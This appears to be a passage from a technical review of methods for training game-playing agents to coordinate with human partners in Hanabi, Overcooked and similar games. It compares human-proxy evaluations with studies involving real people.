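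The human study had 16 participants, who each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, whose order varied, they built alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an expert human, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert. The AssistanceZero assistant had trained with the anchored-search model based on all the recordings. On a five-point scale, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitating assistant. They also needed significantly fewer block placements and removals with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone (p < .05, one-sided test). They liked that it learned from corrections. For example, after a person removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the rest.

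The study shows that an assistant trained with a human model built from only 18 recorded sessions can help people. It doesn't show that anchored search caused the benefit, because participants never worked with an assistant trained with an ordinary clone.

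## Scores with simulated partners and scores with people

An agent may score well with a simulated person simply because it trained with a similar one, as some of the Minecraft assistants did. Researchers still use these tests because games with people are slow to collect and produce scores that vary enormously.

In the single games with 56 testers, piKL3's average score had a standard error of 1.28 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 9.6 points between games. Researchers would need roughly 1,400 games with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference between two agents at the usual significance threshold. Hu, Wu and colleagues had trouble collecting more games than they did because it was hard to find enough people who would play in good faith and to manage anonymous matches between them.

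A human proxy can easily play thousands of games. It can be useful even if its scores differ from people's, as long as it ranks agents in the same order. Suppose people average 17 points with one agent and 15 with another. A proxy that scores 22 with the first and 20 with the second overrates both agents but ranks them correctly. If another proxy scores 16 and 17, its scores are closer to people's, but it ranks the wrong agent first. Absolute scores matter mainly for deciding whether an agent is good enough to use.

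### Hanabi proxies made from 148,000 games

For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players followed the H-Group conventions, a large published system of signals that people learn piece by piece and combine in different ways.

The researchers first trained clones with a memory on these games. They then refined each clone by self-play with a penalty for departing from the original clone τ. Training minimizes

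$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \parallel \pi),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. Here λ is a share between 0 and 1 rather than a number of points, and the final proxies used values from 0.1 to 0.3. The penalty is the forward KL divergence, which seems a sensible choice for a stand-in that should keep the whole range of human habits.

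Self-play made the clones much sturdier. The table shows how each of the four proxies plays with copies of itself.

| Proxy | Average score | Gain over its clone | Games lost by the clone | Games lost by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player, first | 22.55 | 3.0 | 11.4% | 0.10% |
| Two-player, second | 22.97 | 4.0 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| Three-player, first | 20.88 | 15.7 | 75.8% | 0.34% |
| Three-player, second | 21.21 | 13.9 | 66.0% | 0.20% |

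On average, the three-player clones lost all their lives in 71% of games and the proxies in 0.3%. But the proxies were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves. The two-player proxies predict 63% of moves correctly, and the human move is among their two most probable moves 82% of the time.

Dizdarević and colleagues also checked whether the proxies behave like people in other ways. In the two-player recordings, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when hinting was possible, and the proxies hinted on 45% and 48%. People knew 44% of the color and rank information about the cards they played, compared with 43% and 44% for the proxies. These checks are weak, because two agents with a private code could hint as often as people do but mean something different by their hints.

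Pairing the proxies with clones is a better test, since a private code won't work with a clone. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 in a team with two proxies. The researchers also annotated one game between proxies by hand and found that 88% of the moves followed the conventions. Many of the errors look like ones a person would make, such as using a signal that would have been right in a slightly different position. One player, though, failed to play a blue 3 on three consecutive turns after its partner had signaled it to.

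### Varying the anchor strength

The proxies also made it possible to test the anchor by itself. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a new two-player clone, then refined it by self-play at eight anchor strengths, keeping everything else the same. Each resulting agent played 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Lost games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
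| 0.01 | 43.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 27.0% | 0% |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 32.0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 36.4% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 23.3% | 2.3% |

The clone predicted 67.4% of human moves and averaged 19.53 points when paired with a copy of itself. All eight agents scored well above that with copies of themselves, so a designer who looked only at self-play might see little wrong with the agent trained without a penalty (λ = 0). When paired with the clone, the agents with λ at 0 and 0.01 scored far below 19.53, while most of the others scored above it. Starting from human play was again not enough to keep an agent near human conventions, and neither was adding a very weak penalty.

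Unlike the piKL3 experiments, this one changed only the anchor, so it is good evidence that the penalty itself preserves conventions. The anchor also improved the agent's play. At λ = 0.20, the agent played twelve times as many perfect games as it did without an anchor, though this improvement may depend on the training settings. With the settings used for the proxies, training without an anchor did much worse, and the three-player agent averaged only 3.99 with copies of itself. The researchers didn't search for the best settings for unanchored training.

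### The leaderboard

Entrants in the challenge receive 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games and have to build a partner for the hidden proxies. They register an agent in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games for each number of players, which prevents them from tuning an agent to the proxies. The first leaderboard, from 2025, contains baselines that Dizdarević and colleagues trained themselves, except for the off-belief learning agents, which they downloaded.

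| Agent | Two-player average | Two-player median | Three-player average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 21.04 | 22 | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Anchored self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
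| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to a clone, full data* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 |
| *The proxies themselves* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning, the best two-player entrant, uses no human data. A best response to a clone scores 19.41 with the public games and 22.59 with the full collection, which is almost as much as the proxies score with each other. The agent that used human data therefore beat off-belief learning only when it had a great many games, and then by about 1.5 points. That full-data agent had also trained with a clone of the same players that the proxies imitate.

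The shortage of data hurts anchored self-play even more. This method produced the proxies, which average 22.76, but it scores only 12.76 with the public games. The clone it starts from and stays close to predicts 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for a clone trained on everything. Anchoring an agent to a poor model of people keeps it close to that model's mistakes. The comparison with the best response is imperfect because the best response used a network without memory, while anchored self-play used one with memory. In three-player games, their order is reversed.

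The challenge has an optional second part in which agents predict human moves, and the baselines rank quite differently on it than they do as partners. The clone trained on public games had the lowest loss of the baselines, 0.86, although it was the worst partner. The best response was the second-best partner, but its loss was 10.82, which means it often gave the human move a probability close to zero.

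DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. It received each position in words and had no training on Hanabi. Giving it a description of the H-Group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score. Its median score was zero, so it lost at least half of its games, and the rest must have averaged about 20 points or more. It scored highest in three-player games, but its lead of 0.6 points over anchored self-play is well within chance because it played only 100 games in each setting. These results come from one older model with simple prompts. Later work on language models in Hanabi includes *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, a 2026 paper that *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites.

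### Players the proxies don't represent

Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet paired their proxies with people, which they call the ultimate validation. Until someone does, the leaderboard only ranks agents by how well they play with the proxies.

That program imitates unusually strong players. The two-player games in the data average 23.09 points, while the BoardGameArena games used for piKL3 average 15.88. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs on hanab.live, so the players in the challenge's data seem to be strong even for that site.

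Lost games, which score 0, also seem to be missing, since the lowest score in the two-player data is 1. Bard and colleagues noticed informally that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which would also bias any collection of recorded games toward high scores. Proxies that almost never lose therefore match their data better than they match people. In the tests of piKL3, by contrast, lost games probably accounted for most of the differences between partners. Testing an agent with these proxies might not show that it prompts ordinary players to make mistakes that lose the game.

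The choice of human model also affects how valuable human data appears. Off-belief learning trailed agents trained with human data by about 6 points when the test partners were models of BoardGameArena players, but by 1.5 points with the new proxies. The two comparisons used different agents and different test partners, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change comes from the proxies' robustness.

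Ranking anchored self-play by how well it plays with partners made by anchored self-play is also somewhat circular. Any advantage this gave it was small in the two-player game, since it finished well behind off-belief learning. The full-data best response was more clearly familiar with the test partners, because its clone and the proxies learned from the same recordings. The researchers reasonably list it as a gold standard instead of an entrant.

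### Choosing test partners

When researchers have no human recordings, they often test an agent with a collection of other agents. The results depend on which agents are in the collection. In 2025, Siu and colleagues had many Hanabi agents play 125 games with each of the others. Other-Play with card prediction averaged 16.4 points, and the fourth level of off-belief learning averaged 13.5. With the challenge's proxies, the order was reversed, and Other-Play scored 13.9 to off-belief learning's 21.0. The two studies used different versions of Other-Play, which may explain part of the difference. But the 2025 collection also contained several agents closely related to Other-Play and none that imitated people.

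*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose test partners more deliberately. The method first trains many partners, giving each its own preferences by adding rewards or penalties for certain events, such as picking up a dish, to the game's score. A second agent trains alongside each partner and learns a best response to it, using only the game's score as its reward.

Wang and colleagues next pick a small, varied group of partners. Two partners can behave differently and still require the same thing from a teammate. For example, a cook who stands in a corner and one who paces up and down both leave all the cooking to you. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses to the partners instead of the partners themselves. They describe each best response by a vector of how often it causes each event, and measure the similarity of two best responses by the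 dot product of their vectors. They then look for the group whose table of similarities has the largest determinant. For two best responses with vectors of length 1 and similarity *k*, the determinant is $1-k^2$. It is 0 if the two are identical, 0.36 if their similarity is 0.8, and 1 if they have nothing in common. To include weaker players, they add earlier versions of the chosen partners.

Finally, they divide an agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response. Suppose the best possible score is 60 with a clumsy partner and 200 with another. An agent that scores 60 and 150 with them gets 1.0 and 0.75, so it has room to improve only with the second partner. The average of its raw scores, 105, would not show this. Carroll and colleagues' gold standard agent served the same purpose for a single proxy. By this measure, existing methods did worse with expert partners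 than with moderate ones, and adding training partners helped less.

Wang and colleagues also had people play with five agents in two Overcooked kitchens, so their rankings can be compared with those from the tests. They included self-play, fictitious co-play, hidden-utility self-play and two methods that train with varied groups of partners. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the games with people, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The self-play agent ranked last in every test and in the games with people, so the last column gives the correlation without it.

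| Kitchen | Test partners | Correlation, five agents | Correlation without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval's partners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 |

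Scores with the human proxy reliably identified a bad agent, but in Counter Circuit they were a poor guide to the order of the better ones. Hidden-utility self-play ranked third with the proxy but first with people. The clones for this kitchen were bad models of people, and handling individual preferences well does little to raise an agent's score with an averaged clone.

ZSC-Eval's own partners did best, but five agents are very few for this comparison, and a random order would reach a correlation of 0.60 or more about one time in six. The partners also resemble those used in hidden-utility self-play training, since both methods reward events in the game. This could cause them to overrate the hidden-utility agent, although in Coordination Ring the human proxy overrated it by the same amount.

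### State blocking

In 2026, Kang, Lee and colleagues tested seven agents with both human proxies and people. Their own method, described in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, uses no human data. During training, they choose a situation from earlier games and penalize a partner for coming close to it. If $s'$ is the situation the partner reaches and $\tilde{s}$ is the blocked one, the partner's reward becomes

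$$r - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s}\rVert + \epsilon},$$

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε only prevents division by zero. With several blocked situations, the penalties add up. A cook who is penalized for standing at a certain corner, for example, has to find another way to the pot. Each blocked situation thus produces a partner that is competent but has different habits.

Blocking an essential action, such as fetching a plate, would make the partner useless. The method therefore estimates how much each block lowers the score and gradually stops choosing the most damaging ones. The agent trains to maximize the ordinary score, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners. It is not told which actions are blocked.

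Kang and colleagues first tested state blocking in a grid game where four agents must go to four different goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. In cross-play, state blocking scored 957 out of 1,000, while the best of five other methods scored 236. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 when the researchers removed the blocked partners from training, and to 69 when they removed the copies of the agent instead.

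Forty people then played one-minute games with all seven agents in each of the five standard kitchens, or 35 games per person. They didn't know which agent they had, and the order varied. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen, both with a human proxy and with people. Its teams also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people gave it the best ratings for coordination. The design is strong because everybody played with every agent, but one minute gave people little time to adapt. The researchers also tuned state blocking separately for each kitchen, while the other methods mostly kept their published settings.

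The same agent scored highest in cross-play, the easiest test to run, and in games with people, but the results otherwise differed. The table gives average cross-play scores and soups delivered per game with people for six of the agents.

| Agent | Cross-play, all five kitchens | Cross-play without Asymmetric Advantages | Deliveries with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 225 | 2.9 |
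| Partners that sometimes act at random | 126 | 102 | 2.6 |
| Partners trained for varied behavior | 108 | 119 | 2.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 160 | 1.4 |
| Partners from a generative model | 153 | 132 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 68 | 1.2 |

Even self-play agents score about 500 with each other on the Asymmetric Advantages layout. Without that layout, the rankings in cross-play and with people have the same agents in first and last place, but the four agents in between are in reverse order. Deliveries are an imperfect measure of the team's performance, however. The paper doesn't say whether the count includes the person's deliveries. It probably doesn't, because with some agents the same table lists more objects received than passed, which could hardly happen if it covered both players.

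### How often the rankings agree

Several of the studies discussed so far put the same kinds of agent through a simulated test and a test with people.

| Study | Result with simulated humans | Result with people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, Overcooked | Best response to a clone usually beats self-play and population training | It leads in three kitchens and roughly ties for first in two | Yes, but its lead over self-play is smaller with people |
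| Strouse and colleagues, Overcooked | Fictitious co-play first | Fictitious co-play first | Yes, on the winner |
| Hu, Wu and colleagues, Hanabi | Baseline 23.2, piKL3's stage-two agent about 23.2 | Baseline 16.7, piKL3 17.2 | Both near ties, but each agent had a different simulated partner |
| Wang and colleagues, Overcooked | Self-play last of five in both kitchens | Self-play last of five in both kitchens | Close in Coordination Ring, weak in Counter Circuit |
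| Kang and colleagues, Overcooked | State blocking first of seven | State blocking first of seven | Yes, on the winner |

A proxy seems good enough to show that a new method is much better than plain self-play. But the agreement on winners is weaker evidence than it looks, because in three of these studies the winner was the researchers' own new method, and a method that wins with the proxy but fails with people is less likely to appear in a paper. The lower places matter less to the researchers' claims, and the proxy got those places wrong in Counter Circuit.

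The only clear agreement between the two kinds of score comes from Overcooked, where both cooks see everything and a person can often work around a partner's odd habits. In Hanabi, one odd hint from a partner can lose the whole game, so a proxy has to get the meaning of hints right as well as their frequency. The one Hanabi study in the table can't show whether proxies do this. Pairing the challenge's baselines with a few hundred people from outside the H-Group community would be a much better test, particularly for comparing off-belief learning with the best response to a clone.

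Hu, Wu and colleagues' two agents each scored about 6 points lower with people than in simulation, a much larger gap than usually separates good agents in simulated tests. Tests with a proxy could therefore rank the agents correctly and still greatly overestimate how well they will score with a stranger.

### Which partners people prefer

Even a perfect prediction of an agent's score with people would leave out whether they want to play with it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play with a rule-based agent and a learned agent without telling them which was which. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. That agent used Other-Play, a method that does well with other programs.

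A larger 2025 study by the same group, Siu and colleagues, helps to explain this. They found that how well an agent plays with copies of itself, or with separately trained agents, only weakly to moderately predicted whether people liked it. They conclude that designers should also discourage moves that look irrational to a person, such as discarding a card that the agent knows it could play. Such a discard may be part of a clever plan that the human partner can't see.

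Counting such moves isn't a sufficient test either. An agent that moved at random was among the least likely to play a card it knew was unplayable, probably because it lost so quickly that it seldom knew much about its cards.

In Overcooked, people's opinions of their partners have followed the scores more closely. Wang and colleagues found that participants' rankings generally agreed with the points they had earned, and in the state-blocking study the highest-scoring agent also got the best ratings. One possible reason is that a bad partner in Overcooked gets in your way, which is annoying and also lowers the score. In Hanabi, two agents can reach the same score even if one leaves its partner guessing all game.

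These findings are harder to compare because the questionnaires differ. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers two standard scales for rating an artificial teammate, based on data from 409 people. Of these, 94 played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

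## Agents trained with little or no human data

In the state-blocking study, people gave the highest ratings to an agent that had never trained on human recordings. If training with artificial partners works that well, collecting human games may be wasted effort. Recordings are slow to gather, and those from one kitchen layout are of limited use in another. A model cloned from too few recordings can also be worse than no human model.

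### Fictitious co-play

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues challenged the use of human data with a method called fictitious co-play, which works as follows:

1. They train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed. These agents never meet, so they can settle on different conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, some may go clockwise and others counterclockwise.
2. They keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a version that scores about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent. These stand in for beginners, average players and skilled players.
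3. They freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with a randomly chosen partner in each game.

Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. It doesn't know which partner it has, but it can work this out by remembering how the partner plays. The weaker versions need no extra training because the program saves them while training the stronger ones.

These weaker versions mattered most. When paired with a human proxy, an agent trained with all three versions of 32 self-play agents helped its team deliver 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with the 32 finished partners. With all three versions of just 4 self-play agents, or 12 partners in total, the team still delivered 8.4. This suggests that the method works more by exposing the agent to clumsy partners and the unfamiliar states they create than by covering many conventions.

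### The test with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five standard kitchens, with partners in random order. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, which equals about 3.4 soups per game.

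The other partners were self-play agents, agents trained together in a population of 32, best responses to a clone, and fictitious co-play agents trained without the weaker partners. Teams with the full fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of these (each p < .001). The best response to the clone beat self-play but did about as well as the population-trained agents.

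People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others. The preference was clear over self-play (p < .001) but only just significant over the best response to the clone (p = .047). Strouse and colleagues mention no correction for testing four preferences, and with a simple correction the second result would no longer be significant. People also liked the best response to the clone more than the population-trained agents (p = .003), although the two scored about the same. Training with a human model may therefore have made the agent more pleasant to play with in ways the score doesn't measure.

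The fictitious co-play agent divided its work between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favored one. The self-play agents in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens had shown the same rigid habit, so training with varied partners can remove it without human examples. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

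### How good was the clone?

Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 timesteps in each kitchen. Counting both players, that makes 12,000 human actions, and half of these went to the human proxy. The clone therefore learned from about 6,000 actions per kitchen, compared with about 15,000 for each of Carroll and colleagues' models. (An appendix makes the difference look smaller by comparing 12,000 steps with 18,000. The first figure seems to count both players' actions before the split, while the second counts timesteps.)

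They also stopped training the clone when it scored highest with a copy of itself, which favors a clone that cooks well over one that imitates people accurately. As in 2019, the clones played worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit than in the other three kitchens.

The study compared 96 varied partners with a clone built from the equivalent of two and a half games per kitchen. It shows that varied partners can work better than a weak human model, but not how they would compare with a good one. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and note that Knott and colleagues had made agents more robust by training them with several clones instead of one.

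Three years later, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite result from a study with 80 people. For Counter Circuit, the study used Carroll and colleagues' recordings. Clones had been poor models of people in that kitchen, but teams with the best response to a clone still averaged 54 points, compared with 26 for fictitious co-play. In a new kitchen, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and can ruin a pot with the wrong ingredient, the scores were 85 and 34.

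Liang and colleagues' version of fictitious co-play used only 8 self-play agents. In Strouse and colleagues' tests, cutting the population from 32 agents to 8 lowered the score with the human proxy by about 14%, so the smaller population probably explains only part of the gap. The two studies also used different learning algorithms and networks. A stronger method, which rewards the training partners for varied behavior, beat the best response to the clone in Counter Circuit (76 to 54) but lost to it in the new kitchen (64 to 85). Which approach wins therefore depends on the kitchen and on how well each method is implemented.

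### Generative models of partners

Fictitious co-play needs a separate agent for every way of playing. Liang and colleagues instead train a single network that can play in many styles, a method they call GAMMA. An encoder reads a recorded game and summarizes one player's style as *z*, a list of 16 numbers. A decoder predicts that player's next action from *z* and the player's history so far, $h_t$. Training tries to maximize

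$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid g) \parallel \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid g)$ is the encoder's guess about the style behind game *g*. The first term is behavioral cloning with *z* as an extra clue. The second keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from the curve usually produces a plausible player.

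To train the agent, the program draws a new *z* for each game, and the decoder plays the partner. Since *z* stays fixed during the game, a partner with a clockwise style can keep going clockwise, whereas an ordinary clone without memory would keep changing direction. Values of *z* between those of known players can also produce new partners.

The network can learn from games between artificial agents, from human games, or from both. To use both, Liang and colleagues first train it on 100,000 games between artificial agents, then adjust it with at most a few dozen human games. They also draw *z* from a bell curve centered on the average human style, so the agent practices less with partners that don't play like people.

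| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Kitchen with two soups |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26 | 34 |
| Generative model of that population | 58 | 65 |
| Population rewarded for varied behavior | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of that population | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human players | 60 | 78 |
| Generative model of the varied population, adjusted to human games | 91 | 93 |

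The generative model raised average scores with people in both kitchens when it learned from artificial agents, though the gain from 76 to 81 is not significant. When it learned only from the human games, it raised scores in only one of the kitchens.

The best agent used both kinds of data. Its lead over the best response to a clone is large in Counter Circuit but not significant in the other kitchen (p = .43). Liang and colleagues claim gains of 60% and 43% over the strongest competing methods, but the gains calculated from their scores are about 20% and 9%. They also report one p-value below $10^{-100}$, which a standard test could hardly produce from 80 people playing one game each. The tests probably treated several observations from the same person as independent.

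The difference between the fourth and last rows is the most direct measure of what human games added to an already varied set of partners. The gain was 10 points (half a soup) in Counter Circuit and 5 points (a quarter of a soup) in the kitchen with two soups. Judging by the printed standard errors, the gain in Counter Circuit is probably real, but the other could be chance.

### Partners trained to be incompatible

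A generative model can vary and combine the strategies in its training data, but someone still has to supply those strategies. Self-play agents trained with different random seeds may all learn nearly the same strategy. Rewarding them for taking different actions may not make their strategies more diverse, because two agents in a cooking task can take different routes to the pot and still divide the work with their partners in the same way.

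Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore measure how different two conventions are by how badly they work together. Their method, CoMeDi, trains one agent after another. Each new agent $\pi_n$ tries to minimize

$$-J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha\, J(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta\, J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier agent that it works best with. The first term rewards a high score with copies of itself, and the second rewards a low score with $\pi^*$.

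With only these two terms, agents can cheat by learning a secret handshake. An agent might leave a plate in an odd place at the start, then sabotage the rest of the game if its partner doesn't pick it up. Its strategy could otherwise be the same as the earlier agent's.

The third term, called mixed-play, discourages the agent from responding to a missed handshake with sabotage. The game starts with a random mixture of moves from self-play and from play with $\pi^*$. At a random moment, it switches to ordinary self-play, and the agent earns the normal reward from then on, so sabotage lowers its own reward.

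Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play in a small game where two players on a line of five spaces score by landing on the same space. Without mixed-play, 16% of games between the new agent and the first one ended because a player stepped off the line. With β, the weight on mixed-play, at 0.5, this never happened, and the new agent learned a convention that earned a perfect score with copies of itself. With β at 1, the new agent moved too close to the first agent's convention and got a perfect score with that agent in 24% of games.

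For Overcooked, CoMeDi generated eight conventions, and a single agent was then trained by self-play with an added term for imitating all eight. This closely resembles Lerer and Peysakhovich's augmented self-play, except that the agent imitates artificial players instead of an observed group. In the Coordination Ring layout, 25 people averaged 3.68 with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with a version trained without mixed-play and 2.08 with a self-play agent. They averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, significantly less than with CoMeDi (p = .045).

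Sarkar and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate which of the eight conventions people were following. Twenty of the 25 people mostly matched the first, which is the ordinary self-play agent's own. Yet that agent scored lowest with people, probably less because it followed the wrong convention than because of what happened when people departed from it, as they all did at times. This evidence is indirect because the classifier was applied to games with the CoMeDi agent, which may have influenced how people played.

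CoMeDi did less well in Liang and colleagues' kitchen with two soups, averaging only 27 points with people. An onion cook and a tomato cook can permanently ruin a pot, and CoMeDi's training discourages pairs of conventions that do this. None of CoMeDi's partners cooked with tomatoes, so neither the CoMeDi agent nor an agent trained with a generative model of those partners was prepared for people who did.

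### Training in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues got good results with people by varying the kitchen instead of the partner. In their method, cross-environment cooperation, a single agent plays with copies of itself and tries to maximize its average score over many kitchens,

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J_m(\pi, \pi)\big],$$

where $J_m$ is the return in kitchen *m*. A program moves the onions, pots and serving areas around, so a memorized route is useless and the agent has to respond to where things are, including its partner.

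Self-play agents trained this way can still form conventions, as they did in the foraging game with two goals. Jha and colleagues tried to add varied partners as well, but the combination didn't work well with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work in 2026 with a method called cross-environment co-play. They train several self-play agents across many kitchens and save early, middle and late versions. Then they train a new agent with these frozen partners, changing both partner and kitchen from game to game.

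The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next timestep. This depends partly on what its partner does, so the agent's network has to track the partner. Without this prediction task, the agent did clearly worse in cross-play.

The agent can also adjust to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion while the upper pot already contains two and the nearer pot on the right contains one. With a skilled partner, it usually puts the onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to bring the last onion. With a weak partner, it tends to fill the upper pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking.

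Zhang and colleagues tested six agents with 73 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each person played one game with each agent, all in the same kitchen. Cross-environment co-play scored significantly higher than all the other agents, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained specifically for the kitchen they were tested in.

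Practicing in many kitchens and learning to predict the partner are more likely explanations for its advantage than having more varied partners. By one measure of how much the partners' actions differ in the same situation, its population scored 0.30 across the five standard kitchens, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.43 for CoMeDi.

None of the six agents had trained on human data, so the study doesn't show whether cross-environment co-play beats a best response to a good clone. But cross-environment co-play is more practical in new kitchens, because a designer who relies on clones usually needs recordings of people playing in each one, or at least in similar ones.

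### Partners with human limits

People also react more slowly than self-play agents. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) build such limits into the training partners, using published measurements of human reactions instead of recorded games. Their game is Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently between two flags. They give the agent control of the main engine and its partner control of the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

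Simmons and colleagues train 45 partners to fly as well as they can under different limits. Each partner takes an average of 140 to 190 milliseconds to react, then pauses for another 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can start a new action. It also misses small changes in speed or tilt. They then freeze the partners and train the agent as a best response to the whole group.

In solo play, 20 people pressed the side thrusters an average of 0.9 times per second, compared with 1.6 times for the limited partners and 6.1 times for agents without such limits. On a combined measure of 22 features, the limited partners were much closer to people than the unlimited agents were, but still about three and a half times as far from them as two random halves of the human group were from each other.

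The agents with limits matched people's timing better than their habits. People favored one side thruster over the other, but the agents with limits showed even less of a preference than those without. They also did nothing for 31% of the game, compared with 45% for people.

Simmons and colleagues have not yet tested the trained agent in teams with people, but they plan a study with 100 participants. In tests with four kinds of artificial partner, the agent averaged 251 points, compared with 244 for fictitious co-play and 252 for another population method. They emphasize that it was the only agent that did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it had trained with. This is less impressive than it sounds, as they partly acknowledge, because it had trained with the limited partners, which were the hardest for every agent to work with.

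### Off-belief learning

In Hanabi, much of the difficulty in coordinating with human partners comes from private codes that agents develop during training. Off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2021, prevents these codes from forming by changing what an agent may infer from a move.

The method starts with a fixed base policy $\pi_0$, such as one that acts at random. When the agent estimates its hidden cards, it assumes that all past moves came from $\pi_0$:

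$$P(\text{cards} \mid \text{moves}) \;\propto\; P(\text{cards}) \times P_{\pi_0}(\text{moves} \mid \text{cards}).$$

It then looks for the action that works best if everyone follows the new policy, $\pi_1$, from then on. A random player doesn't choose hints to send a message, so the agent learns little from a hint beyond its literal content. The literal content is still informative because the rules only let a player point out red cards that are actually there.

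Suppose Alice can see whether Bob's card is red or blue. The team gains 10 points if Bob names the right color and loses 10 if he names the wrong one. Alice can tap the table once or twice with no penalty, or show Bob the card for a 3-point penalty. Pairs trained by self-play can learn a code, such as one tap for red, and score 10. But half of these pairs will learn the opposite code, so an Alice and a Bob from different pairs will average zero.

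With off-belief learning, Bob treats the taps as random and can only guess. Tapping then earns nothing on average, while showing the card earns 7 points. Alice therefore learns to show the card, which a person in Bob's place would also understand. She and any partner trained the same way score 7.

For each decision during training, the program draws a set of hidden cards that would be likely if $\pi_0$ had made the past moves, and simulates what happens next. It can't use the real hidden cards, because in real games those depend on what the players meant by their moves.

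An agent that takes hints only literally misses much of what they could convey. Hu, Lerer and colleagues therefore repeat the process with $\pi_1$ as the new base policy. If first-level players tend to hint at playable cards, a second-level player can infer that a hinted card is probably playable. Each level has a single solution for a given base policy, so separate training runs should arrive at the same conventions.

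Hu, Lerer and colleagues originally tested these agents with other agents and with a model trained to imitate human players, but not with people. The fourth level later did best among the two-player entrants on the Hanabi leaderboard, though again only with human proxies. The method also needs hidden information. Sarkar and colleagues point out that a similar method for Hanabi doesn't carry over to Overcooked, where both players see everything, so there is no hidden state to reinterpret.

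### An anchor written in words

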